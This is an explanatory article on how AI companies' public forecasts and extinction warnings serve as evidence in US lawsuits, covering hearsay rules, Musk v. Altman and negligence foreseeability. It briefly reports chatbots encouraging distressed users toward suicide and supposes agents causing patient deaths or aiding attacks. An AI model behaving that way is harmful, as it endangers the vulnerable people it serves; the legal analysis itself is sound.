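# How AI developers' public forecasts are used against them in court and in policy

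## Forecasts, warnings and lawsuits: the background

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to freeze development of the most advanced AI models at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they quote the companies' own leaders on the dangers of AI and allege that the companies know they cannot control what they are building.

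All five are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. Their executives predict in public that their product will soon match or outdo people at most intellectual work, and some estimate the probability that it will cause a disaster. Executives elsewhere rarely make such predictions about their own products.

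A plaintiff who wants to prove that a company saw a danger coming normally has to obtain its internal memos. With AI developers, much of the evidence is publicly available on YouTube. Lawyers, regulators and political opponents quote developers' public statements to show that a harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the company's place would have expected harm of that general kind. They also quote them to show that a company went ahead despite what it knew, or that it misled people. How much a quotation can prove depends on what kind of statement it is, who made it and, quite often, what the speaker said next.

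### Five kinds of statement

A capability forecast is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do by some date. For example, in March 2025 Anthropic told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that AI with the intellectual abilities of a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could appear as soon as late 2026 or 2027 (Anthropic, 2025).

A risk estimate gives the chance of a harmful outcome. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that works on making AI systems act as their developers intend, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Axios explained that people in a lab may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, but people outside it hear the figure as if it were the odds of a crash on a flight they are about to board. A risk estimate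 can also be a ranking in words. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, ranked superhuman machine intelligence as the greatest threat to human survival.

General warnings describe a danger without giving a number or a date. The best known is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

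A safety commitment is a company's promise about its own conduct. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the commitment made by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company tests whether a model can cause severe harm and, if it can, adds security measures and limits on use.

Developers also make marketing claims, which praise a product that already exists. Anthropic's letter to the White House includes one on its second page, where the company describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, as "by many performance benchmarks the most powerful and capable" system on sale anywhere. The forecast about Nobel Prize winners comes a few paragraphs later.

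Courts treat marketing claims and forecasts differently because they can go wrong in different ways. A marketing claim about an existing product is true or false when it is made, and a misled customer may have a case unless the claim is so vague that a judge considers it puffery, a boast that no sensible buyer relies on. Because a forecast cannot be false in that sense when it is made, a court can ask instead whether the speaker believed it and had some basis for it. Securities law also gives certain projections, which it calls forward-looking statements, a safe harbour that protects the company from liability if it meets set conditions.

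Plaintiffs usually don't dispute risk estimates and general warnings. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," the nonprofits write. They cite the statements as evidence of what the companies knew. An estimate is better evidence of this than a warning because it shows how likely the speaker thought the danger was. A warning about "extinction" also leaves plenty of room to argue over whether it covers the much smaller harm that someone suffered.

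A company that breaks a safety commitment can be accused of deceiving the people who trusted it, and one that keeps a commitment jointly with its rivals may face an antitrust suit. In September 2026 AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to slow their development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Another suit, filed within two months of this one, demanded that the same four companies stop development.

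### Who is speaking

Anthropic warned in its S-1 that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. An S-1 is the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before first selling shares to the public, so the warning is clearly the company's own formal statement. But companies list risks in an S-1 partly to protect themselves against shareholders who might later complain that they weren't told, which gives companies an incentive to include every possible risk.

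Courts will usually treat a chief executive's statements about the company's business as the company's own. Other employees' statements are harder to attribute to the company. Hubinger gave the 10% figure as a personal view, but it concerned the subject Anthropic employs him to work on. Federal courts generally let a plaintiff use an employee's statement against the employer if it concerns the employee's job, but California's courts, where the nonprofits sued, look for authority to speak for the company.

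Statements by former employees are harder to attribute to the company. Hubinger was backing Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, by Axios' count, but it would probably not qualify as Anthropic's own statement in either court system. Coxon could still testify about what happened inside the company, and that testimony might do Anthropic more damage than the post.

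The timing of a statement also matters. The nonprofits quote Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, comparing AI development to "summoning the demon", but he said this in October 2014, when SpaceX built rockets and had no AI models to sell.

### The quotations that recur

Critics tend to cite the same few statements together. Capital Brief's opinion piece *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* goes straight from the 2023 extinction statement to a remark Altman made on stage in 2015. Two of the six statements below were spoken, and their wording comes from reporters. Weinberger (2015) wrote down Altman's remark in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, and Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) covers an answer that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave at an Axios event.

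| Date | Speaker and occasion | Exact words | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2015 | Sam Altman, on a personal blog | "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Altman |
| Early June 2015 | Altman, interviewed on stage at Airbnb's Open Air conference | "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | Interview, reported by Weinberger |
| 30 May 2023 | Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and many others, in a joint statement | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | Center for AI Safety |
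| 6 March 2025 | Anthropic, in a letter to the White House science office | "powerful AI systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Anthropic |
| April 2025 | Google DeepMind researchers, in a paper | "we find it plausible that they will be developed by 2030" | Shah and colleagues |
| 17 September 2025 | Dario Amodei, interviewed on stage at the Axios AI+ DC Summit | "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly" | Axios |

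The nonprofits accurately quote the sentence from Altman's 2015 blog post; their ellipsis drops only an abbreviation and a footnote mark. But they omit that Altman was ranking dangers by how bad they could get. In the next sentence, he wrote that other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He also found it hard to hold strong opinions on whether such machines were ten years away or a hundred. At the time, Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and OpenAI did not yet exist.

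The remark about the end of the world is shakier evidence. Altman made it among several quotable lines and then added that there would be great companies in the meantime. Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* gives a looser wording, with "sort of" before the verb, and Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, judged it "at least partially in jest". But Altman also said on the same stage that a president should put perhaps $100 billion into AI safety research, and the blog post from a few months earlier is serious. A defence lawyer can fairly call the remark a joke, but it would be harder to argue that Altman had no real worry when he made it.

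The extinction statement calls for reducing a risk without giving its size or date, but people often cite it as a prediction of extinction. The signatures still show who endorsed that call. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis are listed with their company titles. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed, so a lawyer can't use the statement against all five companies equally.

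Anthropic has stated its forecast with three degrees of confidence. The mildest version is in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei wrote that he thought powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. The letter of March 2025 also says "could" but leaves out the possibility of a much longer wait. Anthropic then summarised the letter on its website as "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and attributed this expectation to the essay, which does not contain it. Critics usually quote the website. This is fair, because Anthropic published the summary itself and because the letter's introduction also says without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

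The DeepMind paper is the most misrepresented of the sources. Shah and colleagues are "highly uncertain" about when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what skilled people can do) will arrive, but they consider 2030 plausible. In a separate passage, they explain that "severe harm" clearly includes risks that "permanently destroy humanity" but not a self-driving car crash. Nolan (2025) combined the two passages in the opening sentence of *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, writing that human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and destroy humanity. The nonprofits repeat this claim, and their footnote cites the news article instead of the paper. The inference has some basis, since the researchers write that AGI might pose a risk of severe harm and their definition includes extinction. But they don't assign that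 risk a probability, and most of the paper is about prevention.

Amodei's 25% is the hardest to pin down because his answer doesn't match the question. The interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", which Axios defined as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said "I really hate that term", then gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well". "Badly" could mean extinction or something much less severe, and he gave no time limit. Reporters interpreted the figure differently. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* tied it to job losses and security risks, while Nolan, writing about the S-1 a year later, treated it as the odds of AI destroying humanity. The nonprofits use Amodei's phrase but add that the threat "according to Amodei" includes a large biological attack, citing a news report from July 2023, more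 than two years before the interview. Amodei may well hold both views, but his 25% was not an estimate of the chance of a biological attack.

### The stages of a civil case

A US civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out facts and explains why they amount to a breach of the law. Filing a complaint does not decide the case. When Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) appeared the day after the November filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

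The defendant's usual first move is a motion to dismiss, which California's state courts call a demurrer. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would then offer any remedy. A quotation cut from its context can be effective at this stage. The defence may ask the judge to read the original, and courts often agree when a complaint relies heavily on a document, but the judge does not yet weigh evidence. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit brought by a mother whose teenage son died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot. The ruling allowed her to pursue those claims but did not find that the company had caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury heard the evidence.

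If the case survives, discovery follows, and each side must hand over relevant internal documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath. This stage may matter most for forecasts, because a plaintiff can compare what an executive said in public with what the company's staff were writing to each other that week. The judge settles disputes over which documents a company has to produce, but does not decide who is right at this stage.

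Next, either side may ask for summary judgment. The judge grants it, ending all or part of the case without a trial, if the evidence leaves no real dispute about any fact that matters. The plaintiff can no longer rely on allegations and needs evidence that could be presented at trial. A quotation that the complaint took from a magazine article, for example, must now be traced to a recording, a document or a witness.

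At trial, a jury or a judge decides what happened and whether the defendant is liable. A judge decides claims under California's Unfair Competition Law, the statute the nonprofits rely on. Plaintiffs who cannot wait until trial may ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can grant if they seem likely to win and would suffer serious harm in the meantime. Most civil cases settle before trial, leaving no ruling on what a company's predictions proved.

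## When a court will hear a company's own predictions

A plaintiff can quote anything in a complaint, but at trial a judge decides which quotations count as evidence. The federal rules make it much easier for a plaintiff to use statements by the opposing company than statements by anyone else. Elon Musk encountered this difference in spring 2026, when a judge in Oakland refused to let an expert witness tell jurors that AI could cause a catastrophe.

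### Getting past the hearsay rule

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts normally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. If a newspaper quotes an engineer who calls a model dangerous, a party normally cannot use the article to prove that the model is dangerous.

A plaintiff who wants to use a developer's forecast has two ways around this rule. One is to offer the forecast as proof of something other than its truth. For example, Altman's 2015 blog post on superhuman AI can show that he had thought about the danger, whether or not the danger is real. That is often all a plaintiff needs when trying to prove what a company's leaders had in mind.

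A plaintiff who also wants to prove that the danger was real needs Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Under this rule, a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opposing side offers it. Lawyers call such a statement a party admission, though it need not admit any wrongdoing and can even be a boast. The rule rests more on fairness between opponents than on the reliability of the statements. A company has no need to cross-examine itself, and it can call its own executive to explain what was said. Courts also don't require the speaker to have had first-hand knowledge, so a forecast isn't excluded just because nobody can have first-hand knowledge of the future.

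The judge must also decide whether a statement counts as the company's own. Official letters and filings do, as do statements by anyone the company authorised to speak on the subject, and by employees who spoke about a matter within their job while they still held it. A company can also adopt an outsider's statement, for instance by republishing it with approval. One conspirator's statements can be evidence against the others if the statements helped the conspiracy and other evidence shows that it existed. The AI users who accuse four developers of illegally agreeing to slow down might rely on this rule if they want to use Amodei's words against Google.

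Outside a conspiracy, a party admission can generally be used only against the party that made it. So Anthropic's forecasts are not admissions by OpenAI, and OpenAI cannot offer Altman's reassuring remarks as proof that its products are safe. But when an opponent quotes a company selectively, Rule 106 lets the company put the rest of the statement before the jury at once if fairness requires it. If a plaintiff read out Altman's line about the greatest threat to humanity, OpenAI could ask for the milder sentence that follows it to be read too.

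### Admissions that a company can explain away

A company can still contest a party admission once it is in evidence. OpenAI could call Altman to testify that the 2015 post was speculation, that his views had changed or that he had been wrong, and the jury would be free to believe him.

A judicial admission is a formal concession made within the lawsuit, usually in the company's answer to the complaint, in a list of agreed facts or in a reply to the other side's written request. The plaintiff no longer has to prove the conceded fact, and the company may not contradict it unless the judge lets the company withdraw the concession. No blog post, interview or S-1 has this effect, however formal its wording.

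Companies rarely concede much through judicial admissions. Suppose a complaint in federal court alleged that Altman had written in a blog post that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity. OpenAI would have to respond to the allegation, but it could admit that Altman published those words and deny that they were true. The plaintiff would then be relieved only of proving that the post exists. A judicial admission also binds the company only in the case in which it was made. In a later lawsuit, a concession from an old answer is usually ordinary evidence, which the company may rebut.

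### Relevance, prejudice and lobbying

A forecast that gets past the hearsay rule must also be relevant, which under Rule 401 means that it makes some fact that matters to the case more or less probable. This standard is easy to meet, but which facts matter depends on the claim. A risk estimate could be central to a suit that accuses a company of conscious disregard, meaning that it went ahead despite actual awareness of a serious danger. The estimate would probably be irrelevant in a copyright suit over the same model.

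Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial if it tends to make jurors decide for a bad reason, usually an emotional one. Hurting the defendant's case isn't enough. A juror who has heard that AI may kill everyone might want to punish an AI company regardless of what the lawsuit is about. The judge can also admit the evidence and tell jurors to consider it only on one point. Unfair prejudice matters much less when a judge decides the case without a jury.

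Statements to government have some extra protection under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court antitrust cases of the 1960s. A company is not liable under antitrust law for asking Congress to pass a law, even if it hopes the law will hurt its rivals. Courts have extended this protection to many other civil claims because the First Amendment guarantees the right to petition the government. The doctrine does not protect shams, such as a baseless lawsuit that a company files only to burden a competitor.

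This protection prevents a court from penalising developers for the petition itself, but their testimony to Congress and letters to the White House may still be admitted as evidence. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court noted that a trial judge could admit evidence of lobbying to show the purpose and character of other conduct, if it was informative and not unduly prejudicial. California's Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Park v. Board of Trustees* (2017), a case about the state law that lets defendants quickly strike out lawsuits aimed at their public speech. To use that law, the defendant must show that the speech is itself the wrong the plaintiff complains of. If the speech is only evidence of some other wrong, the claim can go ahead.

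The doctrine could matter more in the antitrust suit over slowing down. If the developers jointly asked for legislation, they could argue that the request was protected, although a private agreement among themselves would not be.

### One prediction, step by step

In July 2023, Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might be able to supply the missing steps that keep most people from carrying out a large biological attack. He called this a "substantial risk" unless developers put suitable safeguards in place. Suppose someone later used Claude to plan such an attack and the victims sued Anthropic in federal court.

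The victims would first have to explain why they were offering Amodei's testimony. They would not need Rule 801(d)(2) if they offered it only to show that Anthropic was aware of the danger when it released the model. They would need the rule to prove that such models could help an attacker, and the testimony easily qualifies because Amodei was speaking for the company, as its chief executive, about its own business. The Senate's official record would establish his exact words.

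Because this would be an ordinary admission, Anthropic could then respond to it. Under Rule 106, it could ask that the jury see the condition about safeguards along with the warning. It could also describe the safeguards it had added since 2023 and argue that the forecast assumed they were absent. The victims would reply that the safeguards had evidently failed.

Relevance would be easy to establish, since Anthropic's knowledge of this danger would be in dispute. If the plaintiff were instead someone Claude had defamed, the testimony would have almost no bearing on the case, and a judge would probably exclude it. In the victims' case, a Rule 403 objection that the testimony would frighten jurors would be weak, because the jurors would already be hearing about a real attack, and a sentence from a three-year-old hearing would add little to their fear.

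The remaining issue is the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, under which the victims could not sue Anthropic for warning the Senate. But they would be suing over the release of Claude and using the warning as evidence. The judge would probably admit it, perhaps telling jurors to treat it only as evidence of what Anthropic knew in 2023. The jurors would still have to decide how much it proved.

### Musk's case against OpenAI

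The main test so far is *Musk v. Altman*, a dispute over OpenAI's pursuit of profit rather than an injury caused by AI. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of turning a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back. OpenAI replied that Musk had been comfortable with a for-profit company as long as he expected to control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

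Musk brought the federal case in August 2024, after dropping an earlier suit in state court. By October 2025, many of his claims were no longer part of the case, and OpenAI (2025) asked for summary judgment on four others: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial. Musk then dropped the fraud claims on 25 April 2026, days before the trial began, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. That left the questions of whether OpenAI had broken the terms on which it accepted charitable money and whether its leaders had unjustly profited. Musk wanted about $134 billion in damages and an order blocking OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company.

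The dangers of AI came into this indirectly. On Musk's account, the founders chose a nonprofit because a company chasing profit would take too many risks with a technology that could hurt everyone. To explain those risks, Musk's lawyers hired Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell offered the court four opinions:

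- AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
- Without more work on understanding and controlling it, AI poses substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider harm to society.
- Companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite the risks.
- If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they could become catastrophic.

### OpenAI's motion against the "doomer"

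In late February 2026, Musk and OpenAI each asked the judge to exclude some of the other's evidence, as Daily Journal's *Musk, OpenAI seek to bar each other's evidence for fraud trial* (2026) reported. OpenAI wanted to exclude Stuart Russell. In its motion, it called him a "prominent AI doomer" and dismissed his views as "dystopian", "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*.

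The Midas Project, an advocacy group that monitors AI companies, pointed out that Altman had signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside Russell. It also cited OpenAI's charter, in which the company says it is concerned that the final stages of developing artificial general intelligence could become a race without enough time for safety. The group was not a neutral observer, because OpenAI had subpoenaed it in the Musk case. According to its founder, who spoke to The Decoder, OpenAI demanded all the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and others.

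Still, the criticism is largely fair, because calling an expert's fears "dystopian" and "alarmist" is hard to reconcile with Altman's signature. A company can consistently believe that extinction is a serious risk and argue that a trial about charitable donations is the wrong place to discuss it. It can also object to an expert's methods while sharing some of the expert's fears. But those two words dismiss the fears. The charter is the better of The Midas Project's two examples, because the trial was about what OpenAI had promised to do and the charter is one place where OpenAI described its aims.

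The contradiction may cause OpenAI more trouble in a later case. If someone sues OpenAI over a disaster and the company responds that it had always warned the public, the plaintiff could try to read the motion to the jury. A judge might not allow this, since lawyers' arguments are not normally evidence, but OpenAI would at least have to explain the change of tone.

### Two rulings on extinction

Gonzalez Rogers ruled on the motion on 25 March in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She found Russell qualified and allowed his opinions on AI's power, its risks and the incentives to pursue it. OpenAI had argued that these opinions were irrelevant because Russell had not examined the company's safety practices, but she wrote that his views on the technology's power and risks were "directly related to Musk's theory of the case".

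The judge excluded only Russell's opinion about catastrophe. Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction, and Musk's side confirmed at a hearing that Russell did not adopt them as his own. An expert may draw on what other people say but may not simply relay it to the jury. The judge added that, to the extent the opinion relied on unsupported numbers, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value under Rule 403.

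Russell acknowledged at his deposition in December 2025 that these figures were weak. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying, "I can't say where the other widely quoted risk estimates come from." He mentioned a 25% estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu and said that Amodei, Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, were in the same range. He argued that humanity would reasonably accept a risk closer to one in 100 million a year, and that nothing these people said suggested the real risk was anywhere near that low.

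None of the people he named in that answer spoke for OpenAI, so the numbers could not be admitted under Rule 801(d)(2). Amodei's risk estimate is a competitor's opinion in a case against OpenAI, but it would be a party admission in a case against Anthropic, and the plaintiff could quote him directly without relying on an expert. The order therefore offers little guidance on how a court would treat a developer's own risk estimate, and it contains no ruling on Altman's warnings.

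Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how strictly a court may treat second-hand quotations. Musk wanted to use depositions in which two former OpenAI board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were asked about press articles. Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed questions about an *Economist* essay they had written, but not testimony that repeated someone else's *Wall Street Journal* report. She also excluded social media posts in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he had left. She didn't discuss whether the posts could count as OpenAI's own statements, but the rule that attributes employees' statements to their employer usually doesn't cover what an executive says after leaving.

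Musk's lawyer Steven Molo tried again on 30 April, before the jury came in. He told the judge that "we all could die because of AI" and that it was ironic to keep scientifically accepted risks from the jurors, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). The judge answered that Russell could testify about the risks she had found credible. She accepted that AI carries risks, but said, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She did not want the subject to sidetrack a case about a charitable trust, and she did not want the lawyers to exploit it in her courtroom "for the world to see".

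She also remarked on the irony that Musk, despite these risks, was "creating a company that is in the exact same space", as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. NTD quotes her as saying "eviscerating" instead of "creating". That changes the meaning considerably, which is why a court would want the transcript.

The judge ruled in her written March order on the grounds of hearsay and unfair prejudice, while the April exchange was about the scope of the trial. She did not find on either occasion that AI could not cause extinction, or that no court should hear evidence about it. NTD reported that she acknowledged a federal court might eventually hold a trial on that subject.

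### What the jurors heard, and what they decided

Russell testified on 4 May as Musk's only expert witness on AI, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026). He listed dangers including discrimination, job losses, misinformation and emotional attachments to chatbots that lead some users into psychosis. He also described a winner-takes-all contest in which the first company to build artificial general intelligence would keep extending its lead. The judge had limited his testimony, but he still told the court that this contest was itself a threat to humanity.

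The jurors had already heard about extinction from Musk. NTD reported that he testified that AI might cure every disease and make everyone wealthy, "but it could also kill everyone", when he explained why he had helped start OpenAI. He said that he had "extreme concerns" about the technology and that it would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year. Musk was allowed to say this when Russell was not, partly because Musk's beliefs in 2015 were relevant to why he had given OpenAI money. SecurityWeek still described him as skirting the judge's guidance.

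None of this seems to have affected the result. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The deadline was three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (Michigan Public, 2026). The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose.

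Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argued that an appeal would probably depend on when Musk should have realised that OpenAI had changed. An appeal is therefore unlikely to settle whether the judge was right about Russell, since testimony about extinction is irrelevant to whether Musk sued in time.

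Her rulings do not bind other judges, and the objection she raised in April would be much weaker in the nonprofits' suit, where the danger of AI is the subject of the case. A judge sitting without a jury would also have less reason to worry about prejudice. Hearsay could still be a problem where the nonprofits rely on news articles. For their claim about the Google DeepMind paper, they would do better to offer the paper itself at trial.

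They may also find Musk's testimony more useful than the 2014 remark about summoning a demon that their complaint quotes. His AI company xAI had merged with SpaceX by the time of the trial, where he predicted under oath that superhuman AI would arrive within about a year. A federal court might well treat that prediction as an admission by SpaceX, because it concerned the company's business and Musk was running the company. SpaceX could answer that he was testifying in a personal lawsuit, an argument that has a better chance under California's stricter rule.

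## Does predicting a danger make a particular harm foreseeable?

Suppose a court lets jurors hear Sam Altman's warnings about human extinction in a case about a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. The parents' lawyer would argue that OpenAI's chief executive had known for years that AI could kill people. OpenAI's lawyer would reply that Altman was worried about superhuman machines wiping out humanity, which has little to do with a teenager's conversations with a chatbot. Which argument is stronger depends on how broadly the court describes the danger, and negligence law has no fixed rule about that.

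### Where foreseeability enters a negligence case

Negligence is carelessness that injures someone. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the only kind of liability for civil wrongs that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. Some courts may also treat AI models as products and apply stricter rules, but state courts have not clearly settled whether software is a product.

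A plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by taking too little care, and so caused damage that the law compensates. Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that foreseeability can matter to duty, breach and causation.

Judges decide whether a duty exists, and if they find none, the case ends. To decide, judges in most states ask whether harm was foreseeable, but courts in a few, including Arizona and Wisconsin, leave that question to the jury at a later stage.

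If there is a duty, jurors usually decide whether the defendant breached it. They consider how likely an injury was, how bad it could have been and what the defendant could have done to prevent it. The exact injury doesn't have to be foreseeable. Abungu borrows an example from law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they exposed everyone around them to the same dangers.

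Causation has two parts. The breach must be a factual cause of the injury, meaning the injury would not have happened without it. It must also be a proximate cause, which usually means the injury was of the same general kind as the danger that made the conduct careless. Lawyers often explain this with the example of an adult who hands a child a loaded gun. The adult is liable if the child shoots someone, but not if the child drops the gun on someone's toe.

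Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable developer would have expected, so a company's own forecast is only evidence. A chief executive's unusual pessimism or optimism doesn't change whether a danger was foreseeable. But courts also consider what the defendant actually knew, and they expect a company that has discovered a danger to act on that knowledge. A test result showing that a model gives suicidal users dangerous advice would therefore count for much more than an executive's opinion about the next decade.

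A company cannot make a harm unforeseeable by keeping quiet. If its competitors were all warning about a danger, a plaintiff could argue that a reasonable developer would have known about it. Anthropic's warnings are not admissions by OpenAI, for example, but they might help someone suing OpenAI show what people in the industry knew. The warnings would have to predate the conduct in dispute, because courts judge a defendant by what it could have known when it acted.

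### How broadly to describe the harm

Whether a death is foreseeable can depend on the level of abstraction, meaning how broadly or narrowly the court describes the harm. A lawyer could say of the same death that AI killed someone, that a chatbot encouraged a vulnerable user to die, or that one version of ChatGPT did this late in a very long conversation with a user who had claimed to be writing a story. Nearly every death is foreseeable if the court asks whether AI might kill someone, but almost none is if it asks about that version, that conversation and that story.

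Abungu expects plaintiffs to describe risks in general terms and developers to emphasise the strange chain of events that led to the injury. In his hypothetical example, an AI agent that schedules a hospital's operations wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that nobody could have predicted this particular error, which arose from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. In a state where judges examine the details when deciding whether a developer owed a duty of care, that argument might end the case before it reached a jury.

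Abungu would stop this by having judges use broad categories. A developer would owe a duty to anyone who suffers a personal injury because of an autonomous agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). The jury would still consider the details when deciding breach and proximate cause, so the hospital's developer could win by showing that it had tested the agent carefully. The proposal applies to agents that work with little or no human oversight, so it might not cover an ordinary chatbot. It also excludes purely financial losses.

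Abungu sides with plaintiffs because, he argues, developers chose to build systems they can't predict. They could have used simpler models whose workings people can follow, but those models perform worse. One objection is that any complex learning system is opaque. Abungu answers that developers chose the complexity. This isn't fully convincing, because no simple, transparent model can do what a modern AI agent does, and the real alternative was often to build no agent at all. But his answer may be enough for his purpose, because a company that chose to sell a system it can't predict is in a weak position to argue that it couldn't have foreseen what the system did.

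California's courts already work in roughly this way. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co.* (2011), a driver died after hitting a lorry parked beside a motorway. The state's Supreme Court said judges should ask whether a general category of careless conduct is likely enough to cause the kind of harm that occurred, and should leave the details of the accident to the jury. Abungu's proposal would therefore change less in California, where many of the chatbot suits are, than in states such as New York, where he finds that judges look closely at the circumstances of each case.

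A plaintiff would hardly need the developer's forecasts to establish a duty this broad. The forecasts would matter more when the jury considered how much care the company should have taken and whether that care would have prevented this kind of injury.

Ramakrishnan is more worried about discouraging useful products. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do so many things that their developers can't foresee every misuse. He imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet. He thinks it implausible that the developer should be liable simply for releasing the model. He suggests that judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early, sometimes by ruling that the developer owed no duty.

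Abungu and Ramakrishnan would therefore treat some cases differently. If a criminal used an autonomous agent to disable a hospital's computers and a patient died, Abungu would find a duty, because misuse of the agent had led to a personal injury, and would send the case to a jury. Ramakrishnan would give a judge more room to end the case, especially if the agent had only supplied skills useful to everyone.

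He is much less sympathetic to developers when a model behaves outrageously. If a chatbot actively encourages a user to commit suicide, he would let the jury infer carelessness from that fact alone, without evidence about how the company tested it. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the chatbot's behaviour caused the death.

Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, doubts that negligence law can handle AI behaviour that science can neither predict nor prevent, because there is no available precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless if the remaining danger is too great. Courts already apply this principle to medicines. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

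Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had defended itself by claiming its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. He thinks that argument would invite punitive damages. A recent California law also bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but they may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Three warnings and three harms

In 2015 Altman warned of a machine capable enough to wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, whereas the plaintiffs in the chatbot suicide suits describe a product that agrees too readily with people in distress. A developer could take the extinction warning seriously, spend a fortune on controlling superhuman AI and still do nothing that would have protected a user from suicide. When precautions against the predicted danger would not have prevented the harm, the plaintiff is probably describing the danger too broadly.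 The suicide may still have been foreseeable, but the plaintiff needs better evidence than a warning about extinction.

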